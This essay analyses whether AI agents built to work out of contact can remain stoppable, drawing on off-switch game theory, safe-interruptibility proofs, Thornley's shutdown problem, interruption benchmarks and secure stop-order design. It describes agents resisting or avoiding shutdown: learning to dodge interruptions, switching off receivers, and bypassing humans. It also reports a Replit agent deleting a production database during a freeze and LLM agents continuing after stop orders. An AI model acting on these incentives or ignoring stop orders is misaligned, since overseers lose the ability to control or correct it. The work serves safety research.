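# Should AI systems built to work without human contact stay interruptible?

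## What does it mean to interrupt a system that nobody can reach?

An AI system is interruptible if an authorised person can pause, redirect or stop it without the system working against that person. Engineers and lawmakers mostly discuss this property for systems with a working connection, such as a chatbot in a data centre or a factory robot with a red button beside it. Other systems have no such connection for some or all of the time they operate. Drones fly on through radio jamming, underwater vehicles travel below the reach of radio, spacecraft pass behind planets, and software agents run on computers that their owners have cut off from the internet. An order to stop may not reach these systems, and the person who sent it may not find out that it didn't arrive.

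Many of these systems are AI agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define agents as systems that "autonomously plan and act to accomplish complex goals". The definition comes from the companion report to the *2026 Singapore Consensus*, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. An agent differs from a chatbot because its outputs have effects, such as opening valves, deleting files or steering a vehicle.

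The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that an agent's AI model only emits requests, which conventional software carries out. Whoever controls that software can halt the agent by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. This is reassuring for an agent in the cloud, but much less so for one that can run offline, because its designers prepared it to work without a connection.

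A system's command link is the channel that carries orders to it and reports back from it. Uncrewed aviation has the most developed vocabulary for such links. A 2023 working paper of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes the link as a logical connection, whatever the physical means, that carries the pilot's control inputs to the aircraft and the aircraft's status back. The US aviation regulator's glossary, reproduced in PilotsCafe's *Lost Link (LL)*, separates an uplink for commands from a downlink for status, which is useful because either can fail alone.

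### Interruptible, supervised, obedient

Principle 8 of the Singapore companion report requires that operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely and "at any point", and that the agent be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. Formal definitions in the theory of learning agents also cover whether the agent has any incentive to prevent the interruption. A distant machine's actions, such as pumping water, often can't be reversed, so the working definition here keeps only pausing, redirecting and stopping.

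The words "at any point" are harder to apply, because taken literally they rule out every system that is ever out of contact, including every spacecraft that passes behind a planet. A more useful reading requires a known stop delay, which is the longest time between a decision to stop the system and the system reaching a safe state. A safe state is one in which the system can stay without new orders and with acceptably low risk. Under this reading, a system with a stop delay of two seconds and one with a delay of two days are both interruptible, but few people would trust them with the same tasks.

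Being interruptible differs from being supervised, which means that someone is watching. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats meaningful oversight as both monitoring agents in real time and overriding them where necessary, but a system can allow one without the other. In February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. Perez recounts that riders walked past a marked stop button for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. The escalator could have been stopped at any time, and many people could see it. In 2019, by contrast, people on Earth could perhaps watch spacecraft at Mars but could not intervene. Engineers sent no commands for about eleven days when the planet passed behind the Sun, while some spacecraft kept trying to send data home, according to NASA JPL's *What's Mars Solar Conjunction, and Why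 Does It Matter?* (2019).

Interruptibility also differs from obedience, which means doing what one is told. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents with AI agents, shows that obedience is an unreliable way to stop an agent. In 45 of 81 incidents involving less autonomous agents, control failed through the same channel that users relied on to give instructions, and their attempts to redirect the agent also failed. In one case from the study, a coding agent from the company Replit ran destructive commands on a live system during an explicit freeze and deleted a production database. Such an agent is disobedient, but it is still interruptible if someone can cut it off from outside.

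An agent can also be too obedient. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop order therefore needs authentication, which is proof that the message comes from someone entitled to send it and that nobody has altered or replayed it. Distance makes these problems worse. When no one is near enough to cut the power, the agent's obedience may be the only safeguard, unless its builders have added a stop unit. This is a separate, simple component that can halt the system without the AI's cooperation.

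### Why contact fails, and how much of it remains

The environment can cut off a system without anyone intending it. Sea water absorbs most radio signals within a short distance, mountains block them, and remote sites may have no network at all. According to a conference document from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, changes in how radio waves travel can interrupt an aircraft's link for longer than is acceptable. Some gaps are predictable. NASA announced in December 2025 that it would have no contact with any Mars mission from 29 December to 16 January, because the Sun would be between Earth and Mars. NASA JPL's *NASA's Mars Fleet Lies Low With Sun Between Earth and Red Planet* explains that engineers prepare for such periods by sending each spacecraft a list of simple commands to carry out alone. Contact can also be lost without warning, as happened that month when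 the orbiter MAVEN passed behind Mars and never re-established contact. Stahl (2026), in *NASA has lost a spacecraft around Mars. Is MAVEN gone for good?*, reported that NASA thought recovery "very unlikely".

An adversary can also cut off contact on purpose. Jamming drowns out a command link or navigation signal with deliberate radio interference, and a cyberattack on the network between operator and machine can have a similar effect. Unlike bad weather, an adversary can choose when contact is lost. Anyone with a jammer can stop a drone that is designed to halt when it loses its link, or keep the owner from recalling one that is designed to carry on. The drone may not be able to tell an attack from bad weather, since it registers only that no valid message has arrived.

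The remaining cause is that people choose to cut off contact. A military unit keeps radio silence because transmissions give away its position. A clinic may run an agent on an unconnected computer to keep patient records private, and the operator of an industrial plant may isolate its control network to keep attackers out.

Developers sometimes choose to keep a connection to their models. When OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply models to the US Department of War, it kept them in the cloud and declined to put them on edge devices, which are computers in the field that can run a model locally. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says it did so because cloud deployment lets it check for itself that the customer respects its limits, and because fully autonomous weapons would need edge deployment. This is the company's own account of its contract, but whether or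 not it is accurate, a developer with no connection to a running model can neither observe how people use it nor withdraw it.

Systems differ in how much contact remains, as well as in why contact fails. MAVEN has none. A system with intermittent contact can receive an order, but only when contact next resumes. A system that can only receive, such as a vehicle listening under radio silence, can take an order promptly but cannot confirm it, so the sender does not know whether the system stopped.

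Not every gap in contact counts as a loss. *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority, 2024) classes a link as only interrupted while it is unavailable, broken up, too slow or too corrupted to trust, as long as a set decision time has not run out. Loss of contact, as used here, likewise begins when no valid message has arrived for longer than a set time, which someone has to choose. A garbled message does not reset the clock, because it is not valid.

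### Two routes to a stop

Stops are rarer than talk of kill switches suggests. Perez had language models from two rival laboratories code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and they found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 he retained. Where a stop was possible but absent, and the harm was physical or the system acted autonomously, what was missing was mostly the technical capacity to stop the system. Machine coding of press-style incident records is imprecise, but the pattern is plausible because vehicles and robots are hard to halt from a distance unless someone has built in a way to do it.

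A system can be built to stop when it receives an order or when its permission to run expires. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommends using both methods when a coordinating agent has a team of sub-agents. When someone shuts down the coordinator, it signals its sub-agents to shut down too. Each sub-agent also has a time limit, so that it shuts down by itself if it loses contact with the coordinator. The signal is quicker and can be selective, but if the coordinator crashes before sending it, or the network between them fails, only the time limit stops the sub-agents.

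Railways used silence as a stop signal long before computers. Under an 1898 rule book that Perez consulted, the guard of a stalled train on London's Metropolitan Railway had to walk back along the line and lay small explosive charges on the rails. When the next train set one off, its driver had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat its absence as a danger signal, so going ahead normally required a positive sign that the line was clear. Many process plants take the idea further, so that a loss of power or signal by itself moves the process towards a safe state. Perez notes that this is the dominant practice in the industry, though the technical standard does not require it.

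When the link is dead, only permission that expires still works, because no signal has to reach the system. Engineers call this permission a lease, and it lapses at a set time unless someone renews it. The system needs an onboard clock and a component that acts when the time runs out. A lease also helps with dangers that nobody foresaw, because it lapses whatever has gone wrong. *Regulating AI Agents* observes that a kill switch that fires on particular events requires someone to anticipate and specify those events beforehand.

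Time-limited permission is an imprecise way to stop a system. Once contact is lost, nobody can bring the expiry forward, and a healthy system will stop even if its owners want it running but cannot reach it to renew. Losing contact also changes what interruption means. A person with a working link can interrupt the system by declining to renew its permission, but without the link, the system stops because of a decision someone made earlier, when they set how many hours the permission would last.

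Operators can deliver an order to stop in person as well as by radio. A technician can drive to a machine in a field and open its circuit breaker, but cannot reach one in orbit around Mars.

### Able to work alone, or closed to contact

"Operates without human contact" can describe two different kinds of system. The first can keep working when it loses contact, and it accepts commands again when the link returns. The second must not be contacted, and its designers have closed it to all incoming messages.

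The practical case for independence mostly concerns machines that can work alone. Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations*, argue that systems which halt, wait or follow a fixed script when communication fails create their own risks. They imagine an automated port cut off from its remote supervisors while container ships approach. If the AI pauses all docking, ships queue and burn fuel. If it keeps to the old schedule, it may ignore worsening weather or a vessel in distress. They would rather have it rearrange the docking order, signal how uncertain it is, and wait for human control to return. The example is hypothetical and untested, but the problem is easy to recognise. *Regulating AI Agents* adds the economic point that oversight is costly and can undermine the autonomy for which people buy agents. Neither argument justifies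 ignoring a valid stop order that does get through.

Only a design that forbids contact can conflict directly with a stop order, because a stop order is itself a contact. Even these designs often leave a way to stop the system. A vehicle under radio silence can't transmit, but it can usually still receive. An isolated network blocks remote messages, but a person at the console can still switch the machine off. The direct conflict arises when designers want no incoming message to have any effect, usually because they fear that an enemy will forge one. That fear is reasonable, but it has to be weighed against losing any way to call the system back.

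### A pumping station with one contact window a day

These distinctions are easier to test on an invented case, in which an AI agent runs a remote pumping station. The agent reads the water levels, decides when the pumps run and works around minor faults. The operator's office is several hours away by road. The station has one satellite contact window a day, at 09:00, when the agent sends its report and receives any orders. Nothing about the station is secret or hostile. It can work without contact, but its owner would like more.

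Suppose that at 09:30, just after the window has closed, the operator learns that the water upstream is contaminated. A stop order sent by satellite must wait 23 and a half hours for the next window, or 47 and a half if that window fails. A technician in a truck would get there sooner. If the station's satellite terminal has broken down, no order will arrive by satellite, and the pumps will run until someone reaches the site or the agent's permission lapses. Switching off the pumps isn't always safe either. It may leave a town without water or let a basin overflow, just as abruptly halting a chemical plant can cause the release that the halt was meant to prevent.

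The outcome depends on three behaviours of the agent. Listening covers when its receiver is on and which messages it accepts as genuine. Signalling covers what it sends, such as a report on its condition or an acknowledgement of an order. Default behaviour is what its designers have set it to do after it loses contact: keep pumping, pump less, or shut down in an orderly way. The threshold for lost contact must be longer than 24 hours, or the station would enter its default behaviour every morning before the satellite came into range.

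## Does building for independence give an agent a reason to ignore a stop order?

The pumping-station agent misses most orders because its satellite link opens only once a day. Suppose its operator installs a permanent link and lets the agent decide when to switch on the receiver. One could argue that an agent built for independence would leave the receiver off.

For almost any goal, an agent that someone stops halfway usually achieves less than one that carries on. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If the designers also add a goal of staying disconnected, for example by deducting points for every minute that the link is open, then keeping the receiver on lowers the agent's score even if no stop order ever comes. An agent that picks whatever scores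 best on its goals would avoid both losses by switching off the receiver, and it doesn't need to fear being stopped to do so.

Designers can prevent each step of this argument from holding. An agent loses something by being stopped only if it plans beyond the moment of the stop. If the pumping agent scores each decision by the water level ten minutes later, it has almost nothing to lose from a stop tomorrow. Using the receiver counts against the agent only if someone has designed its objective that way, and a navy that wants a vehicle to keep quiet can disable its transmitter without rewarding it for silence. A preference for not listening also has no effect if the agent can't reach the switch, for instance because the receiver feeds a separate stop unit.

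### Learning to avoid the button

An agent can also learn to avoid being stopped, even if nobody designed it to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns from rewards. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains on half of its trips outside, and a person then shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. The robot learns to stay indoors because it treats the interventions as part of the task. A robot with more options might learn to disable its stop button.

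Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. An interruption scheme has three parts. An initiation function, I, maps the history so far to a number between 0 and 1 for whether an interruption is due. An interruption policy sets what the agent does instead of its normal work, such as halting or backing away from a cliff edge. A cap, θ, limits how reliably the agent complies, because an agent that always complied from the start might never explore the situations where people interrupt it. At each step the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I, and otherwise follows its own policy. The cap has to rise towards 1 over time, so that eventually the agent complies whenever an interruption is due.

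Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if its past interruptions leave no lasting mark on what it learns. In the long run, it acts as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether a learner has this property can depend on a single term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), each of which is the future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After every step they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward just received, r, and a discounted estimate for the next state, s′:

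- Q-learning uses r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all possible next actions a′.
- Sarsa uses r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next.

Q-learning computes its update target from the best action available in the next state, so the target doesn't change if an operator forces the agent to halt there. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, so the halt lowers its target. Over many repetitions, Sarsa learns to assign low values to states where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by computing Sarsa's target with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

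They also give a small example of how much the difference can matter. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, an agent can earn 0.9 a step by staying where it is, which is worth 1.8 in total, or 1 a step by moving to a second state, which is worth 2. Operators sometimes interrupt the agent in the second state, and it then earns nothing and has to go back. If they interrupt it at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays where it is forever, and the operators never get another chance to interrupt it.

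The proofs extend to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment. This counters the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown. *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), a notice from the AI safety institute MIRI, presented the work as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building agents that let people correct them or switch them off.

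For a disconnected system, though, the result doesn't cover whether a stop order arrives or whether the agent keeps its receiver on. Orseau and Armstrong say explicitly that I and θ describe what happens once someone has pressed the button or a signed message has arrived. Safe interruptibility may even make the receiver less secure. A safely interruptible agent acts as if no further interruption will come, so a receiver that only carries stop orders is of no use to it. The agent has no reason to sabotage the receiver, but if listening uses battery power, it would benefit from switching the receiver off.

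The guarantees for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa hold only in the long run, for agents that can try every action in every state again and again, which a drone that might crash cannot do. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly without a table of values. Developers commonly train language models with methods from this family. Orseau and Armstrong also set aside scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, because the agent should prepare for them, and an agent that ignores future interruptions won't. A lease that lapses at a known hour is a scheduled interruption too.

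### When other agents are learning too

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that an agent can also learn from interruptions to its neighbours. In its example, Adam's self-driving car travels ahead of Bob's on a road too narrow for passing. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely. Adam's brake still works, but he is afraid to use it, even when the road is snowy. Giving each car a learning rule that is safe for a single agent would not prevent this.

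The definition for single agents relies on an optimal policy, which an agent can't have independently when its results depend on what other agents do. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a weaker requirement that agents keep exploring everything and that what an agent learns from a given step not depend on how likely interruptions are. Agents that observe every agent's actions meet this requirement if they use a rule like Q-learning. Agents that see only their own actions don't, because they can't tell a neighbour's forced halt from a chance bad outcome in the environment. This can be fixed by signalling to every agent whenever any agent has been interrupted, so that each can discard that step from its training data.

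That repair depends on communication. In a jammed swarm, one drone may receive a stop order without its neighbours detecting it, and those neighbours would then train on steps they should discard. A simple precaution is to let such systems learn only between missions, after their operators have collected and compared the logs.

### Why an agent might wait for a human

Safe interruptibility removes a reason for an agent to avoid its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a positive reason to leave the switch working. They describe a robot considering an action whose value to a human it doesn't know for certain. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do well by the human, and a human who knows what they want will allow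 good actions and block bad ones. The robot therefore has a reason to wait and keep the off switch working, because it can learn from the human's choice whether the action is good.

This incentive exists only if the robot is unsure what the human wants and the human decides reasonably well. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Wängberg and colleagues, shows that a robot has less reason to allow the switch-off if it is too sure of the human's wishes and knows that the human makes mistakes, while a robot that is too unsure asks so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the robot estimates the human's preferences from what the human communicates. The robot never disables its switch if the human is fully rational. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch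 working only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

In all of these models, the robot gets an answer whenever it asks, but a disconnected agent may not. If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, acting without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. An informed human would allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

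Suppose the agent reaches the human only with probability q. If it must stop when it gets no reply, asking is worth 8q, which beats the 4 from acting alone only when q is above 0.5. If it can proceed without a reply, it gets 8 when it reaches the human and 4 when it doesn't, so listening is worth 8q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 4q. That is 4q more than acting alone, so listening is worthwhile whenever 4q exceeds the value lost by listening.

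| Chance of reaching the human | Act alone | Ask; silence means stop | Ask; silence means proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 7.2 | 7.6 |

Whether a system listens for stop orders is therefore a separate choice from what it does when it hears nothing. A designer who worries that a lost link would paralyse the system has a reason to let it keep working without contact, but no reason to switch off its receiver. An agent that must halt whenever it gets no reply has a reason to stop asking if the link is poor, because asking would mostly lead to halting. The halting rule then undermines the stop order it was meant to support, unless the agent cannot act without asking.

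The best default depends on the stakes. If the bad outcome is worth −60 instead of −20, acting alone is worth −4, so an agent that hears nothing should stop. Listening is then worth 8q, which is more than when the bad outcome is worth −20, at any given q.

The argument against listening is strongest for systems with the worst links, because they gain the least from keeping a receiver on. At q = 0.1, listening adds only 0.4, so a small penalty for opening the link is enough to outweigh it. Designers are also most likely to reward independence in these systems. To address this, they can leave out the penalty or keep the receiver out of the agent's control.

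The example looks better than real cases partly because it assumes that silence tells the agent nothing about whether the action is good. An enemy may jam the link just when a human would have called the action off. If contact fails in exactly the bad cases, an agent that proceeds in silence gets 4, the same as if it had never listened, while one that stops gets the full 8.

The other assumption is that the agent scores outcomes as the human does. Suppose its designers made an error, and it scores the bad outcome as +10 too. The agent now scores acting alone at 10 and asking at only 8, since the human will block a fifth of its actions. Even if silence means proceed, listening lowers the score it expects by 2q, so a better link gives it a stronger reason not to listen. People most need the stop order to work in this case, and the off-switch game offers no protection here.

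### When the agent knows things the human doesn't

The human in the example knows whether the action is good, but the operator of a distant machine often has less information than the machine, which has the sensors. Garber and colleagues extend the off-switch game to this situation by giving the human and the AI different observations. They find that even an AI that fully shares the goals of a perfectly rational human can do best by sometimes bypassing that human.

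The paper's main example is about deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the deletion code is legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Code that matches the system is worth +3 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. Legacy code fails harmlessly on version 2.0, for −1, but modern code crashes the machine on version 1.0, for −5. If the AI always asks, the human can't tell which type of code it wants to run, so the best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of +1. The pair do better, averaging +7/4, if the AI runs legacy code without asking, because a mistake there does little harm, and asks only about modern code, which could crash the machine.

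A better communication link can make an AI defer to a human more or less often. If the AI can send everything it has observed, there is a best strategy in which it always defers. For limited communication, Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the AI one extra possible message takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. In other games, the AI defers less when the human can send less. More communication never lowers the best result the two can achieve together, but it can lead them to a plan in which the AI acts alone more often.

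This matters for narrow links, such as an underwater vehicle's connection that carries a few bytes an hour. An engineer can't assume that a slightly richer status report will make the vehicle more likely to wait for orders. But the examples prove only that the effect can occur, and Garber and colleagues ask how often such cases arise in practice. Their model has a single round, a rational human and feedback that carries no penalty. They cite earlier work by Freedman and Gleave, which found that the original game's main results depend on that last assumption. It doesn't hold for a system that uses power or gives up some secrecy with every exchange.

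### Thornley's shutdown problem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley states the difficulty more generally in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents which satisfy some innocent-looking conditions on rational preference will often try to influence the button, even when that means giving up something else they value. Roughly, an agent that ranks every possible future against every other will usually rank some futures with a shutdown above or below those without one, which gives it a reason to try to bring about the higher-ranked futures.

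Thornley's remedy is to give the agent preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time. A pumping agent of this kind would prefer moving 50 tonnes of water in a ten-hour run to moving 40, but it would have no preference between any ten-hour run and any twenty-hour run. Slightly improving one of those runs wouldn't change this, as it would if the agent rated them as equal. The agent therefore has no reason to give anything up to run longer. To train such an agent, Thornley and colleagues proposed a reward that shrinks each time the agent repeats the same run length over a series of trials. The agent learns to vary how long it runs and to work well whatever the length. They tested the method in small grid worlds.

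A standard objection in decision theory is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can make a series of trades, each acceptable to it, and end up with something worse than it started with. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. A more practical objection is that success in a grid world is weak evidence that training would produce the same pattern in a capable general-purpose model.

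Thornley's proposal relies on resistance to shutdown leaving the agent at least slightly worse off, so that an agent with nothing to gain from a longer run won't resist. But if the designers have rewarded disconnection, switching off the receiver makes the agent better off. The agent does have preferences between runs of the same length, so it prefers a ten-hour run with the receiver off to a ten-hour run with it on. The proposal removes the agent's interest in running longer, but the reward for disconnection still gives it a reason not to listen for a stop order.

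### How language-model agents respond to interruption

Agents built on language models only loosely fit the theoretical description of an agent that optimises a stated goal, so their behaviour has to be measured. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 165 web tasks, such as finding routes on a map or managing an online shop. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, sends the agent a new message partway through a task, by default after 60% as many steps as an uninterrupted run took. The message adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a condition. None of the messages is a stop order, so the benchmark tests redirection, which is only one part of being interruptible.

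When the message added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks as amended, and the weakest, Mistral Large 3, about 23%. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the message. In one failure, a user who had asked for walking and driving times changed the starting point. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old address in the form, so it gave times for the wrong journey. For someone directing a machine from a distance, this is worse than no reply, because the acknowledgement suggests that the order has taken effect.

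The figures don't measure the models' willingness to comply. The comparison runs never received the extra message, and no run had the full request from the start, so the results can't separate trouble with interruptions from trouble with the tasks. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to a real stop order. One of its 16 risk categories, interruption failure, covers agents that carry on after an explicit instruction to stop, pause or wait for review. The category's 67 scenarios include warehouse transport, drone inspection, irrigation and dispensing medicine, all with simulated tools. After the stop signal, another language model plays a user who presses the agent to continue, for example because the job is nearly finished or a deadline is close. This simulated user is not allowed to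 claim that anyone has lifted the stop. The agent fails if it runs queued operations, resumes without clearance, or acknowledges the pause but keeps working. Each of the 12 models went through every scenario twice, once with a prompt that stressed trust in its judgement and once with one that stressed caution.

Most models usually stopped. According to one of the four AI judges, Llama 4 Maverick, agents failed in 12.3% of these episodes on average. Llama 3.3 70B accounts for most of that average because it failed in 91% of its episodes. Ten of the 12 models failed in less than 10%, and GLM-5.1 and two Claude models never failed. Developers' rules on shutdown may explain some of this spread, though the benchmark doesn't test for that. Interruption failure was also among the less common problems in the ratings from Jia and colleagues' main judge, GPT-5.4, where the average failure rate across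 all categories was 47.1%.

The exact percentages are uncertain, partly because the models used to judge the episodes disagreed. Llama 4 Maverick's verdicts showed agents resisting or delaying corrections in 84.7% of the relevant episodes, while GPT-5.4's verdicts placed that category among the lower ones. People who checked a sample of episodes from all categories agreed with GPT-5.4's individual verdicts 78% of the time. The episodes were also short, at most four turns, and the stop signal always reached the agent. Other research has found that language models sometimes resist shutdown, but models can behave differently when tested, which makes both good and bad results harder to interpret.

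Jia and colleagues looked closely at four of the interruption failures and found that the main cause of each was poor reasoning about authority. The agent gave in to a user who pressed it to continue but had no right to lift the stop. All four failures happened after the second turn. This pattern looks more like excessive compliance than self-preservation, and it needs a different fix from those that follow from the theory. Jia and colleagues propose an interrupt latch, which disables the tools the agent would need to continue until someone with authority releases it. Like a stop unit, the latch works without the agent's cooperation, but a signal still has to reach it.

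## What should a disconnected system keep listening for?

To receive a stop order, a system that is out of contact most of the time needs at least a receiver that works without transmitting, set times when that receiver is on, and a stop message short enough to get through a poor link. It also needs a second channel that fails for different reasons from the first, and a physical stop control that people nearby can use. The receiver should feed the stop unit directly, so that the agent can neither switch it off nor decide which messages count.

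### Receiving without transmitting

Listening doesn't break radio silence, because an antenna only picks up waves that are already passing. Some receivers leak a faint signal from their own circuits, but shielding reduces it.

Missile submarines have worked this way for decades. An article in the archive of the Naval Submarine League, a US association for submarine professionals and supporters, describes them as keeping radio silence while remaining continuously reachable. They rely on very-low-frequency (VLF) radio, which penetrates tens of metres of sea water. The Federation of American Scientists' *Submarine Communications Shore Infrastructure*, part of a US Navy plan from the mid-1990s, calls the broadcast at 14 to 60 kHz the backbone of the system. Each channel carries 50 bits a second. Edwards (2010) explains that submarines can't answer at these frequencies because the transmitting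 antennas are dozens of miles long. The broadcast covers whole oceans, so detecting it doesn't help an enemy locate the recipients.

Submarines generally have to choose between staying deep and receiving messages quickly. To receive VLF, a submarine has to stay fairly shallow or float an antenna near the surface, where an enemy might detect it. Extremely low frequencies, at 40 to 80 Hz, reach several hundred feet down but carry only a few characters a minute. The US Navy used them as a "bellringer", a brief signal for the crew to come shallow and receive a faster broadcast, until it dismantled the transmitters in 2004. A satellite link is much faster but requires a mast above the water. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shipboard Communications Equipment*, from the same Navy plan, concludes that no single system or frequency band meets every need.

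For a small battery-powered machine, the main drawback of constant listening is the power it uses. A receiver that draws one watt uses 24 watt-hours a day if it is always on, but only 0.8 if it is on for two minutes every hour. With the shorter schedule, a stop order can be delayed by up to 58 minutes. Listening windows also depend on accurate clocks. A clock that drifts by 20 parts per million gains or loses about 1.7 seconds a day. After 60 days without correction, the machine's two-minute window would overlap with the sender's by only 16 seconds. The machine can widen its window as the possible clock error grows, or the sender, who usually has mains power, can repeat the order for longer. An enemy can also use a fixed timetable to work out when to jam, so a military system might vary its windows according to a secret schedule shared with the sender.

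The pumping station from the earlier example doesn't need secrecy, but it could use the same method. A one-way pager receives messages without replying. If the station had a similar receiver wired to its stop unit, an order sent at 09:30 could arrive within minutes instead of at the next morning's satellite pass.

### Backup channels and buttons

A second channel helps little if the same event disables both. One jammer may block two radios on neighbouring frequencies, and two satellite terminals may share a power supply. At sea, sound is an alternative to radio. According to another article from the Naval Submarine League, acoustic systems have useful ranges of tens or hundreds of nautical miles in sea water, while low-frequency radio can cover thousands through the air.

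A physical stop button protects people who have no radio, such as a farm worker in the path of a driverless tractor. Anyone should be able to press it without proving who they are, because there may be no time for a check, and a vandal can do only limited damage when he has to visit each machine in person. Restarting the machine is less urgent and can require a key. In war, the person nearby may be an enemy, so a military vehicle might need a lock on its stop button.

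### The loss of a Global Hawk

A machine whose receiver is left on may act on the wrong message. On 29 March 1999, a US Air Force Global Hawk, a large uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft, was flying normally on a test from Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system (FTS)* (1999), it received commands from an uninvolved test range to arm and destroy itself. It crashed in a restricted area without injuring anyone.

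The signal came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where another team was testing a termination transmitter, FlightGlobal reported. The rules required teams to coordinate frequencies only with others in the same training area, and the two bases were in different ones. The transmitter was more than 250 km away, but the programme manager told the journalist Guy Norris that the aircraft was flying high enough to pick up the signal. The aircraft then carried out the procedure correctly. According to Time, it shut down its engine, erased classified data and set its flaps for a dive. Time added that the aircraft could not distinguish between the two teams' signals.

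The standard termination signal of the period was a simple sequence of three audio tones (Tow, 2011, *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*). The tones specified the command but did not identify the sender or the intended aircraft.

In November 2001, the US lost a missile to another false termination. The missile was on course and under control when its termination system activated during a handover from a ground transmitter in Alaska to one on an aircraft, according to NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001).

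These losses led to a replacement system that uses digital messages. *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS) Flight Demonstration and Results* (Tow and Arce, 2008) describes a message that identifies the test range, the transmitter and the intended receiver. It also contains a counter to prevent forgery and extra bits that let the receiver repair transmission errors. The system encrypts each message with a secret key. By March 2011, Tow had counted about 40 ground tests and 40 flights without a failure. Forty flights are too few to show that false stops are rare, since even at a rate of one in 14, there would be no false stops in 40 flights about 5% of the time. The design is better evidence, because a receiver that checks these fields would have ignored the signal from Nellis.

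### How a receiver checks an order

A newer machine could use a digital signature instead of a shared secret. Before releasing the machine, the operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key and stores the public one in the stop unit. A stop order then goes through these steps:

1. The operator writes a message containing the machine's identity number, the command to stop, a counter and an expiry time.
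2. The operator's computer uses the private key to calculate a signature for that exact message and sends both.
3. The stop unit uses the public key to check the signature. If anyone has changed a single bit of the message, the check fails.
4. The stop unit checks the identity number and the expiry time, and rejects any counter that isn't higher than the last one it accepted.
5. It saves the new counter in permanent memory and halts the machine.

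The counter prevents a replay, in which an attacker records a genuine order and sends it again after the machine has restarted. It needs no clock, and the machine can miss some messages and still accept the next. But a counter can't detect a delay. Suppose an enemy jams a stop order while recording it. The machine has never seen that order's number, so the enemy can deliver the recording weeks later, during a different task. An expiry time prevents this if the machine's clock is right. If the clock runs fast, or an attacker feeds it a false satellite time, the machine will reject genuine orders as out of date.

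With a shared secret, anyone who captures one vehicle and extracts its key can forge orders to every vehicle that uses the same key. A captured public key can't be used to forge orders, only to check signatures. But signatures are long. A common type is 512 bits, which takes about ten seconds to send in a VLF broadcast and 28 minutes at three six-bit characters a minute, roughly the speed of the old bellringer.

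A shared-secret code can be much shorter. At that speed, a 32-bit code would take less than two minutes to send, but an attacker guessing at random would need thousands of years on average to find it. On a fast link, the same code would be far too short. Shared secrets are therefore still reasonable on very slow links, provided that each vehicle has its own.

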